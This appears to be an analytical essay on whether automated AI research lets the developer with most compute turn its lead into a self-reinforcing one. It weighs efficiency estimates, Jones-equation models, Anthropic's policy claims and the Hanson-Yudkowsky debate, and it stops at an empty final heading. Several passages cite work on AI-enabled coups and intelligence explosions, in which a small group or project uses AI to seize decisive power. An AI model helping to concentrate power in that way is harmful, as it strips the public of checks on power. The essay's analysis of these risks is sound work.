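# Automated AI research and whether a compute lead reinforces itself

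## How AI research is done and what automation would change

AI research and development is the work of finding better methods, data and code for building AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ researchers to do it and give them large amounts of computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Automating AI research means handing part or all of this work to AI systems. Those systems also run on compute, so a company that automates its research can do more research by running more chips. People who study AI progress disagree on whether this would let the company with the most compute keep extending its lead. The answer depends largely on whether rivals could still learn one another's methods through publications, conversation and hiring, as they have so far.

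### Doing more with the same compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, data and code that lets a developer reach the same AI capability with less compute. A common example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. Its loss measures how well it predicts text, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. By this measure, efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

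The 700 figure is rough and looks high for methods alone. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted the calculation. But computing also got cheaper. According to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the price of a unit of compute fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves roughly 60-fold for everything other than hardware.

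The post's own estimate comes from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. With data and model size fixed, better algorithms account for about a 30-fold gain. Better data and better use of data bring the total to about 300-fold, though that multiplier comes from the smallest version of GPT-2, where the data gains look largest. The plausible range is therefore tens to hundreds of times. Even at the low end, a developer using 2026 methods would have a very large advantage over one using 2019 methods on identical chips.

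### What goes into research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, spreading the large ones over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which leads to further ideas. An AI system can take over part of this work, for instance by proposing hypotheses. Under full automation, teams of AI systems would carry out the whole cycle.

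Cunningham and colleagues' model has three research inputs: human labour, experiment compute and research inference compute. Experiment compute is the computing power a developer uses for trial training runs and tests of new ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Research inference compute is the computing power it uses to run trained AI systems that do its own AI research ("inference" means running a trained model).

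Experiments use a lot of compute because small tests can mislead. Anson Ho, in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer short of chips has trouble telling which of its ideas are good. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting a country's access to compute may therefore slow its algorithmic progress as well as its training runs.

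People are the only one of these inputs that a rival can hire away. Researchers who change jobs bring their skills and their memory of what worked and what failed, so a single hire transfers both labour and methods. A rival with enough money can buy its own chips, if suppliers have any to sell, but the chips come with no knowledge of how the leader uses the same hardware. The same is true of research inference compute, and the AI system running on it is the developer's own model, which a rival cannot hire or learn from in conversation at a conference. Chan and colleagues expect that copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel as long as there is compute for them, and that companies might then employ fewer human researchers. Both changes would shrink the share of the research workforce that a rival can recruit.

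Automating research gives a developer less of an advantage if it sells access to the model that does the research, because a rival can rent the same labour for its own work. But the rival cannot rent a model that the developer keeps in-house, or the record of the developer's in-house experiments.

### Shared progress and a developer's own

Models of AI competition treat algorithmic progress as either exogenous or endogenous. Exogenous progress reaches every developer at the same rate, whatever each one invests, while endogenous progress depends on a developer's own research inputs.

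*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the exogenous assumption. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a constant budget. Each year, hardware improves by a factor h and algorithms and data by a factor a, and both developers benefit equally. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by a factor s each year. If both start with an amount of compute C, then after t years the constant-budget developer has the equivalent of C × (a × h)^t and the frontier developer has C × (s × a × h)^t. The ratio between them is s^t, which depends only on the growth in spending. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100, the constant-budget developer eventually catches up.

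Using one factor a for all developers assumes that they draw on a common pool of ideas at the same speed, no matter who made the discovery. Giving each developer its own factor, determined by its own inputs, assumes that each relies mostly on its own research. Fogelson and colleagues call their use of a shared factor a simplification. A frontier company may keep its innovations from spreading, which slows progress for everyone else. They argue that their long-run result holds as long as shared progress does not stop altogether, but grant that catching up may take a long time. That delay could largely determine who leads over the next few years.

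The record of the last few years fits neither assumption well. One of Ho's earlier papers modelled progress as a function of time alone. He concedes in his Epoch AI essay that this implied every lab had equally good software at any given moment, "which is clearly false". The error also affects measurement. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, which outsiders cannot see. A statistical model that includes only compute and dates can therefore attribute progress to the wrong cause. Ho accepts that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated.

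Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure both the progress developers share and the advantages they keep private. Using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, they estimated how scores on a broad knowledge and reasoning test depend on training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest periods. Differences between developers were larger, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between models from the same company, so it is hard to treat a company's methods as equally efficient across its models.

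These numbers don't cleanly separate shared knowledge from private research. When every developer improves in the same period, they may have learned from each other, or each may have found the same improvement separately. Mertens and colleagues also count the use of "teacher models" among the things that can make a developer efficient. This is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and when the stronger model belongs to another company, the efficiency comes from that company's research. The private part of these estimates is therefore a rough upper bound on what developers worked out for themselves. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research.

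Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some innovations are worth more to developers with more compute. Compared with the LSTM, an older network design, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in very small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. They extrapolate that two scale-dependent changes of this kind could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, but the extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact share is unreliable. Still, a published innovation can help the developers with the most compute more than others, as the transformer did after Google researchers published it in 2017.

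### The Jones equation

Economists who study the returns to research often start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is:

dA/dt = I^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and I is research effort, usually measured as the number of researchers or the money spent on them. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort increases the rate of improvement at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate; if λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as efficiency rises. The proportional growth rate of A, (dA/dt)/A, is I^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive and effort is constant,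 this rate falls as A rises.

The two exponents combine into r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency can also grow at a steady rate only if the rise in I^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. A developer that puts in 1% more effort at every date therefore ends up with r% more efficiency in the long run. With r = 0.5, four times the effort eventually gives twice the efficiency.

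Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the exogenous view is a special case. If λ and β are both zero, efficiency grows at a constant rate regardless of investment. If λ is 1 and β is zero, the result is Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which the growth rate is proportional to effort. Positive values for both fit the evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that ideas get harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

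The equation leaves open whose effort and whose efficiency it describes. Jones wrote it for an economy with a single stock of ideas. In that setting, progress can depend entirely on research and still be close to exogenous for any one developer, whose own research is a small part of the total. Studying leads requires giving each developer its own A and I, then deciding how much of everyone else's research to count as well. Erdil and colleagues face the same difficulty with computer chess, where the relevant input could be the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. They also report that often no measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which assumes that effort makes no difference. If AI is like their other cases, the historical figures alone will not show that a developer's own research drives its progress,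 and the argument that it does would rest more on the equation's logic than on its fit to the data.

So long as I is a headcount, it comes from outside the equation. Better training methods do not produce more human researchers, except slowly, through revenue and hiring. An AI workforce is different. How much research it does depends on the compute that runs it, K, and on how much work each unit of compute performs, which better methods increase. In the simplest version I = K × A, and the equation becomes:

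dA/dt = K^λ × A^(1−β+λ)

With compute in place of people, the growth rate of efficiency is now K^λ × A^(λ−β). The exponent on A rises from −β to λ−β because each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration. Published estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1. If r is below 1, growth on fixed compute still slows, but 1% more compute eventually raises efficiency by r/(1−r)%, compared with r% for 1% more research effort before. At r = 0.5, that is 1% instead of 0.5%.

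The formula I = K × A leaves out a good deal. A stands for training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently finished models run. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as two separate stocks in an appendix, since progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Better training also makes AI researchers more capable, not just more numerous, and little is known about how much a more capable researcher is worth in this setting. The formula also assumes that AI systems do all the research and that experiments use no resources.

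Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the opposite extreme and treat experiment compute as the only research input. Progress in their model depends on compute, but better methods do not add to research effort, so one advance does not speed up the next. They note that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

### Leads in compute, efficiency and months

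Leads in compute and in algorithmic efficiency are both ratios. A compute lead is how many times more computing power the leader has than the follower. An algorithmic efficiency lead is how many times more compute the follower would need than the leader to reach the same capability. A lead in months is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that uses twice as much compute as a follower, with methods three times as efficient, has six times the follower's effective compute. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, training compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, and it grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last. Efficiency differences mattered far more among smaller models.

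Converting an efficiency lead from a ratio into months requires knowing how fast the follower improves, and estimates vary widely. The standard figure is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is now tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual cut in the compute needed to reach a capability that another model already has. That kind of progress is what matters for a follower, though the estimate describes the most efficient models across the field rather than any one company's. If the follower adds no compute, a threefold efficiency lead is worth twelve months at the standard rate, just under six at Ho's and between three and five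 at MIRI's.

A lead can grow as a ratio while it shrinks in months, so anyone who says that automation widens or narrows leads needs to specify the unit. Suppose that automation widens an efficiency lead from threefold to ninefold and speeds up the follower's progress from threefold to 81-fold a year. The lead falls from twelve months to six. But six months at the new speed contain as much progress as two years did at the old one, so the follower is further behind in what its systems can do with the same chips.

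A claim that a lead reinforces itself needs to specify why the lead grows. A lead is self-reinforcing if it grows because of the lead itself, without further outside advantage. A developer that pulls ahead because investors give it more money each year has a growing lead, but the money may have nothing to do with its methods.

Whether automated research produces self-reinforcing leads depends on how much a developer's algorithmic progress depends on its own compute, and on how much of that progress leaks to others. A spillover is a gain that one developer gets from another's research without doing or paying for it. The two factors can vary separately, since compute might produce a great deal of progress that rivals copy within weeks, or secrecy might hold while extra compute produces very little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and illustrates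 how much leakage can matter. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, and racing is worthwhile partly because a lab bears only some of the danger that its own speed creates. When each lab's research also advances every other lab's frontier, the lab bears all of the danger that its research adds, and this reason to race disappears.

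## The case that compute leads reinforce themselves

The most direct statement of this view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China. Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". A common objection to US export controls on AI chips is that Chinese developers who can't get enough chips will find more efficient methods instead. Anthropic replies that finding better methods itself takes compute. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements, and each improvement makes all of its chips more useful. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research.

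A more tentative version dates from January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to American ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if export controls kept China from getting the millions of chips he thought the most powerful systems would need, only the US and its allies would have such systems. He said it was unclear whether this would last. But since AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

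Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to individual companies and government projects. Their April 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-enabled coups*, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. They think the first project to automate AI research might quickly develop capabilities far beyond its competitors'.

Each of these texts covers only part of the argument. The full argument is that extra chips run extra AI researchers, which find better methods. Those methods let the same chips run more or better researchers. And because few humans take part in the work, few people can carry the methods to a rival.

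### More chips, more researchers

In the simple formula I = K × A, doubling the chips doubles the AI workforce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) divides the same product by the compute that one AI researcher needs, which gives the number of researchers.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. One leading developer's current compute could run enough of these systems to equal at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

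This step holds only if AI systems can replace researchers rather than just help them, and the leader spends its extra chips on research. A company with twice as many chips that uses most of them to serve customers may do no more research than a smaller company with few customers. Comparisons of single training runs can also mislead. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million for one model, but press reports said the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. Both sides used their extra chips largely for research and development, so the gap in research compute was probably much smaller than the $6 million figure suggested.

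For a compute lead to reinforce itself, the rival must also be unable to rent the leader's AI researchers. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers already use American models as tools in their own AI research. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that companies use new models in-house for months before releasing them. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and still had not released it when the three published their work in April 2025. If automation speeds up progress, the same delay would leave the renter much further behind than it does now.

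### More researchers, better methods

Additional researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers and experiment compute are poor substitutes, adding AI researchers without adding chips soon contributes very little. One of their two estimates suggests that they are good substitutes, and the other suggests that they are poor ones.

This bottleneck weakens the case for self-sustaining acceleration more than the case that compute leads turn into better methods, because a developer with more chips can run both more automated researchers and more experiments. Anthropic's version of the argument starts from experiments, so it would hold to some extent even if people still did all the thinking.

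In one of their two models, however, Whitfill and Wu measure a developer's experiments by dividing its experiment compute by the compute it uses to train its main models, on the reasoning that research on larger models requires larger tests. By this measure, a developer with ten times the chips that also trains models ten times as large can run only as many relevant experiments as its rival. It would still have the bigger models, but it wouldn't necessarily find new methods any faster. The size of its research advantage then depends on whether results from small tests hold in large models.

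### Better methods, more researchers again

So far the leader's advantage in research comes only from its chips. The advantage starts to reinforce itself when better methods enlarge the research workforce, because the larger workforce can then extend the leader's advantage in methods.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought report from August 2025, gives an idea of the possible scale. It starts with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as a human. After a millionfold increase in effective compute, which is about six years of progress at recent rates, there might be 30 million systems, considerably more capable than the original ones and thinking 120 times as fast as a human. These figures are only illustrative, because the conversion from effective compute to researchers is one person's estimate.

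As Chan, Winter and colleagues note, a developer can also put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that an acceleration driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company. In their view, one that also relied on AI to improve chip design and manufacturing would spread across many countries and industries, because many of them take part in making chips.

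The strength of this feedback depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on whether better training methods also improve finished models. The feedback also requires the leader to keep its improvements to itself. Otherwise the rival can also run more automated researchers on its chips, and the leader keeps only the advantage its own chips originally gave it.

### Fewer people to carry the methods out

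Today, many of an AI company's researchers need to use its best models and know how it trains them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that once AI can develop AI, companies could replace these researchers, potentially leaving only senior leaders with access to the most advanced systems. They worry that nobody would then be in a position to object to a misuse of power. Fewer people would also be able to take a method to a competitor.

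In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), host Daniel Filan suggested that employees who move between companies prevent any company from keeping very deep secrets, and perhaps from getting very far ahead. Davidson agreed that this probably narrows the gaps between companies somewhat, but neither estimated by how much.

This step matters only if hiring and conversation are now an important way for methods to spread, and rivals have no other ways that work nearly as well. Anthropic's paper doesn't mention researchers changing jobs. The leaks it identifies are smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, and automating research wouldn't stop any of them.

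### Weak, middle and strong forms

People who say that leads reinforce themselves may mean different things. In the weak form, the follower doesn't catch up. In the middle form, the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's grows. In the strong form, the lead in months grows, so the follower takes longer and longer to reach the leader's current capability.

The simplest version of the Jones equation with an AI workforce, dA/dt = K^λ × A^(1−β+λ), helps separate the three forms. Suppose two developers share no methods and have the same fixed amount of compute, but one started four months earlier. The second developer then follows the same path four months behind, so the gap in months never changes. The efficiency ratio between them grows if r is above 1 and shrinks towards 1 if r is below 1. A head start alone can therefore produce the middle form but not the strong one.

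A leader with k times the chips also moves along the path k^λ times as fast. If k is 4 and λ is 0.5, the leader moves twice as fast, so the follower takes twenty-four months to match the leader's first twelve. That lag of twelve months grows to twenty-four after two years. This growing lag is the strong form, and it holds even if r is not above 1.

However, this argument requires both developers' stocks of chips to stay fixed. If their compute grows at the same steady rate, the lag in months increases at first, then levels off at the time the follower's compute takes to grow k-fold. After that, the lag keeps growing only if the compute ratio grows too. Any spillover shortens the lag.

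Amodei asserts only the weak form, and only as a possibility. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly assert the middle form. They cite a 40% chance that in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be comparable to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, though it would still be a lead of four months. Forethought assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a factor of 1,000. The finished version of the forecast also gives roughly 40%, so by Forethought's estimate it is somewhat more likely than not that four months would bring less progress than this.

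They add that a project with a large enough lead could extend it, as measured in months, by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. If the lead itself provides the money or influence to do this, it reinforces itself through markets and politics rather than through research.

Anthropic comes closest to the strong form. Of its two scenarios for 2028, it favours the one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". But the US advantage in chips is also growing in that scenario, because American and allied manufacturers are expanding while export controls hold China back. The lead in models could therefore grow without reinforcing itself. Anthropic uses the phrase "self-reinforcing cycle" for a different process, in which a leading US attracts allies, customers and scientific talent, which then help it stay ahead.

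Chan, Winter and colleagues give a related warning that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. They also say that the spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power, and they don't predict which effect would be larger.

### The 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic estimates that the best American models are currently at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It says that "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US and its allies act soon. It asks governments to do three things:

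- Stop Chinese developers from getting American chips through smuggling or data centres abroad, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Restrict access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and by helping American developers share information about it.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

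The first two bear directly on the lead in capabilities. The third is mainly about market share and influence.

By Anthropic's own account, a compute lead has not been enough so far. It cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers, distillation and evasion of the export controls. If that is right, distillation and evasion have largely offset any compounding so far, and the forecast depends on governments being able to stop them.

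Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. A rough calculation suggests that the range is plausible, though not necessarily because of compounding. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that the US will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls become stricter. If this ratio holds, both countries triple their compute each year, and neither learns anything from the other, China eventually falls about 26 months behind in the simple model above. If instead both get every new method at once, and these methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the gap is about 13 months, all of it due to the difference in chips. Private methods therefore double the lead in this example. Distillation could shorten the lead in either case.

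Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It is asking the US government to limit the chips available to Chinese developers, who compete with it for customers, to cut off their access to its models, and to help American companies sell abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing of Anthropic's paper "is no coincidence". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its position. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* had earlier objected to Amodei's framing, which it read as a choice between domination by an American AI and domination by a Chinese one.

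Anthropic has an interest in this argument but could still be right. It also quotes Chinese executives who say a shortage of compute is one of the main constraints on their progress. These executives have an interest too, since they want to buy more chips. Their statements are decent evidence that compute matters, but they don't show that a compute lead reinforces itself.

### Countries and companies

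Anthropic's case is about competition between countries. If a compute advantage compounds into an algorithmic one, the American company with the most chips should also pull away from other American companies, but Anthropic never says this. In its favoured scenario, a small number of developers are at the frontier, all in the US. Amodei likewise expected several American companies to have the millions of chips required. Export controls don't stop these companies from buying the same chips, and the companies can hire one another's staff far more easily than a Chinese company can.

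The case for one company pulling away from its domestic rivals therefore rests mainly on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They expect fewer projects at the frontier because training costs are rising, because automation could let the first project to achieve it pull ahead, and because governments might merge projects. They think these reasons outweigh the reasons to expect more projects, which are that catching up may get easier, thieves may steal models, and growing profits may attract new companies. But the number of developers was still rising when they wrote. The data they cite on the models that cost most to train include four groups between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that.

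## The case that leads stay limited

So many developers could reach the frontier partly because none of them had to discover everything for itself. The first argument that leads stay limited is that ideas spread, so a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals as well. The second is that extra AI researchers soon add little, because experiments, time and harder problems hold them back. Either argument could be right without the other. Automation could speed up the leader enormously, and its rivals would speed up too if ideas spread fast enough. And if extra researchers add little, a developer that kept every secret would still gain hardly anything from running more of them.

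### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local improvement

The argument that ideas spread is older than today's language models. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, disagree about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. The book collects blog posts they wrote mostly in late 2008.

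Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that owns tools useful for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. He argued that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a company that closes itself off has to find them all by itself.

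He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while cumulative advantage, where past wins help a competitor win again, widens it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

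Yudkowsky expected improvements to AI programs, and "the compound interest earned on those improvements", to stay where they were made because the programs of 2008 had so little in common. One program could hardly use what another had learned, or a change to another's code. A program could modify itself far more easily than it could sell the modification to a program with a different design.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible designs and then converge on a few. By the end of the debate, he thought the main disagreement was about locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating many small pieces of content, and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a rapid series of powerful insights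 into AI design. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective. Hanson thought even this was nowhere near enough, and he saw no evidence that such a series existed.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post, checks the predictions both men made in their debate and finds that Hanson did much better on this question. Developers converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge hand-coded database of facts that Hanson thought was a promising route to AI.

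Yudkowsky has also claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. If an AI can play better without centuries of human knowledge, a project may not need the wider community that Hanson had in mind. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed quick progress by narrow tools. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, he thought a sudden takeoff very unlikely because the brain seems to consist of many different modules. AI Impacts records a similar view, that intelligence depends on many specialised tools. Language models fit Hanson's view better than AlphaGo Zero does in that they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But one transformer can learn a very wide range of tasks, which fits less well with the idea that intelligence needs many specialised parts.

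Convergence removes the barrier that Yudkowsky had in mind, but a rival still has to find out about a compatible improvement before it can use it. The remaining barrier is secrecy, as in Hanson's own UberTool story, in which a company keeps its improvements to itself. The 2023 post also credits Hanson with seeing that progress would depend heavily on computing power. That prediction weakens the case for limited leads, because chips, unlike ideas, can't leak in conversation.

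### How secrets leak

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Critics thought China's large pool of talented researchers would let it do better. The group replied that neither country could get far ahead in methods, because "algorithmic secrets are leaky". Developers learn about a rival's model by talking to it and by reading the papers and technical descriptions the rival publishes. They also hire away the rival's top researchers with higher salaries and ask them what they know. The group says this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

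Leaks could explain that pattern, as could similar amounts of compute or several companies finding the same improvements independently. Cases in which one group deliberately rebuilt another's work are more direct evidence. Anson Ho gives two in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team knew only the general design, and its program scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

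Ho suggests that a breakthrough may spread partly because rivals learn that it is possible and then work to reproduce it. To prevent this, the leader would have to hide the result as well as its methods, which would mean not selling the product.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies also need revenue and investors, which gives them a reason to release their systems. The sample is small and partly self-selected (the interviewers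 invited 182 people), so the proportions are only a rough guide.

A security crackdown can also hurt the leader. The AI Futures Project points out that if a government moved researchers to an isolated military base and banned their phones, many would quit and progress would slow. But this slowdown helps rivals only as long as the leader needs those researchers. A developer that had automated its research could tighten security with much less disruption, because it would no longer depend on people who might quit.

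### Why extra researchers might add little

The second half of the case does not depend on leaks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its intellectual labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional, free compute.

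The five gave these estimates of how much faster AI capabilities would advance:

| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace, and how long it would take with the copies | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | about 3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over the longer period |
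| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time and compute that experiments take. One said experiments already had to wait for compute. Small experiments can't always stand in for large ones. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

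The researchers disagreed about how much waste there was to remove. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs in experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold. One thought that allocating people and chips better could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, while another put the gain at 5%. Someone also suggested that a larger workforce might slow itself down, with everyone reviewing everyone else's code.

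Forethought sums up the range as 2 to 20 times faster, which would change the world a great deal but is a small gain from 900 times the labour. If each doubling of labour multiplies speed by the same factor, a developer with twice as many AI researchers as its rival and the same compute for experiments would advance only about 7% to 36% faster.

Like the interviewees, I don't put much weight on the exact figures. There were only five interviewees, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. The scenario is too generous in giving the copies free compute, since automated researchers would really compete with experiments for chips. On the other hand, it assumes the copies are no more capable than the people they replace, and better researchers might get more out of each experiment.

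A developer with more chips can also run more experiments, so the case that a compute lead stays limited depends on obstacles that more chips can't easily remove.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published on Interconnects in March 2026, describes several limits on automated AI research. AI agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's loss, while the best human researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. Agents that run on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent adds much less than the tenth. People still decide which projects get the compute. Lambert also expects each further improvement to take more work as AI systems become more complex.

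He illustrates the limits of parallel work with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers, and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a job can be split among workers, adding workers can never make it go more than ten times as fast. A follower with 1,000 agents would work 9.91 times as fast as a single worker, and a leader with 10,000 agents would work 9.99 times as fast. With ten times as many agents, the leader would be less than 1% faster than the follower.

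The result depends on the 10% that can't be split. If that part is human supervision, further automation would shrink it and raise the ceiling. Lambert expects AI supervisors to have the same problem, since they would also have to find useful work for thousands of agents. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post about an argument by Tom Cunningham, describes how AI systems could do research autonomously and still bring diminishing returns. A developer would then want to spend first on agents and then on people. The exception would be full automation, where people would have nothing left to add.

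The gaps between companies could still be large even if extra agents bring slow returns. Lambert argues against a sudden acceleration, but he also thinks two or three companies are consolidating their hold on the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

### Leaky secrets and large compute gaps

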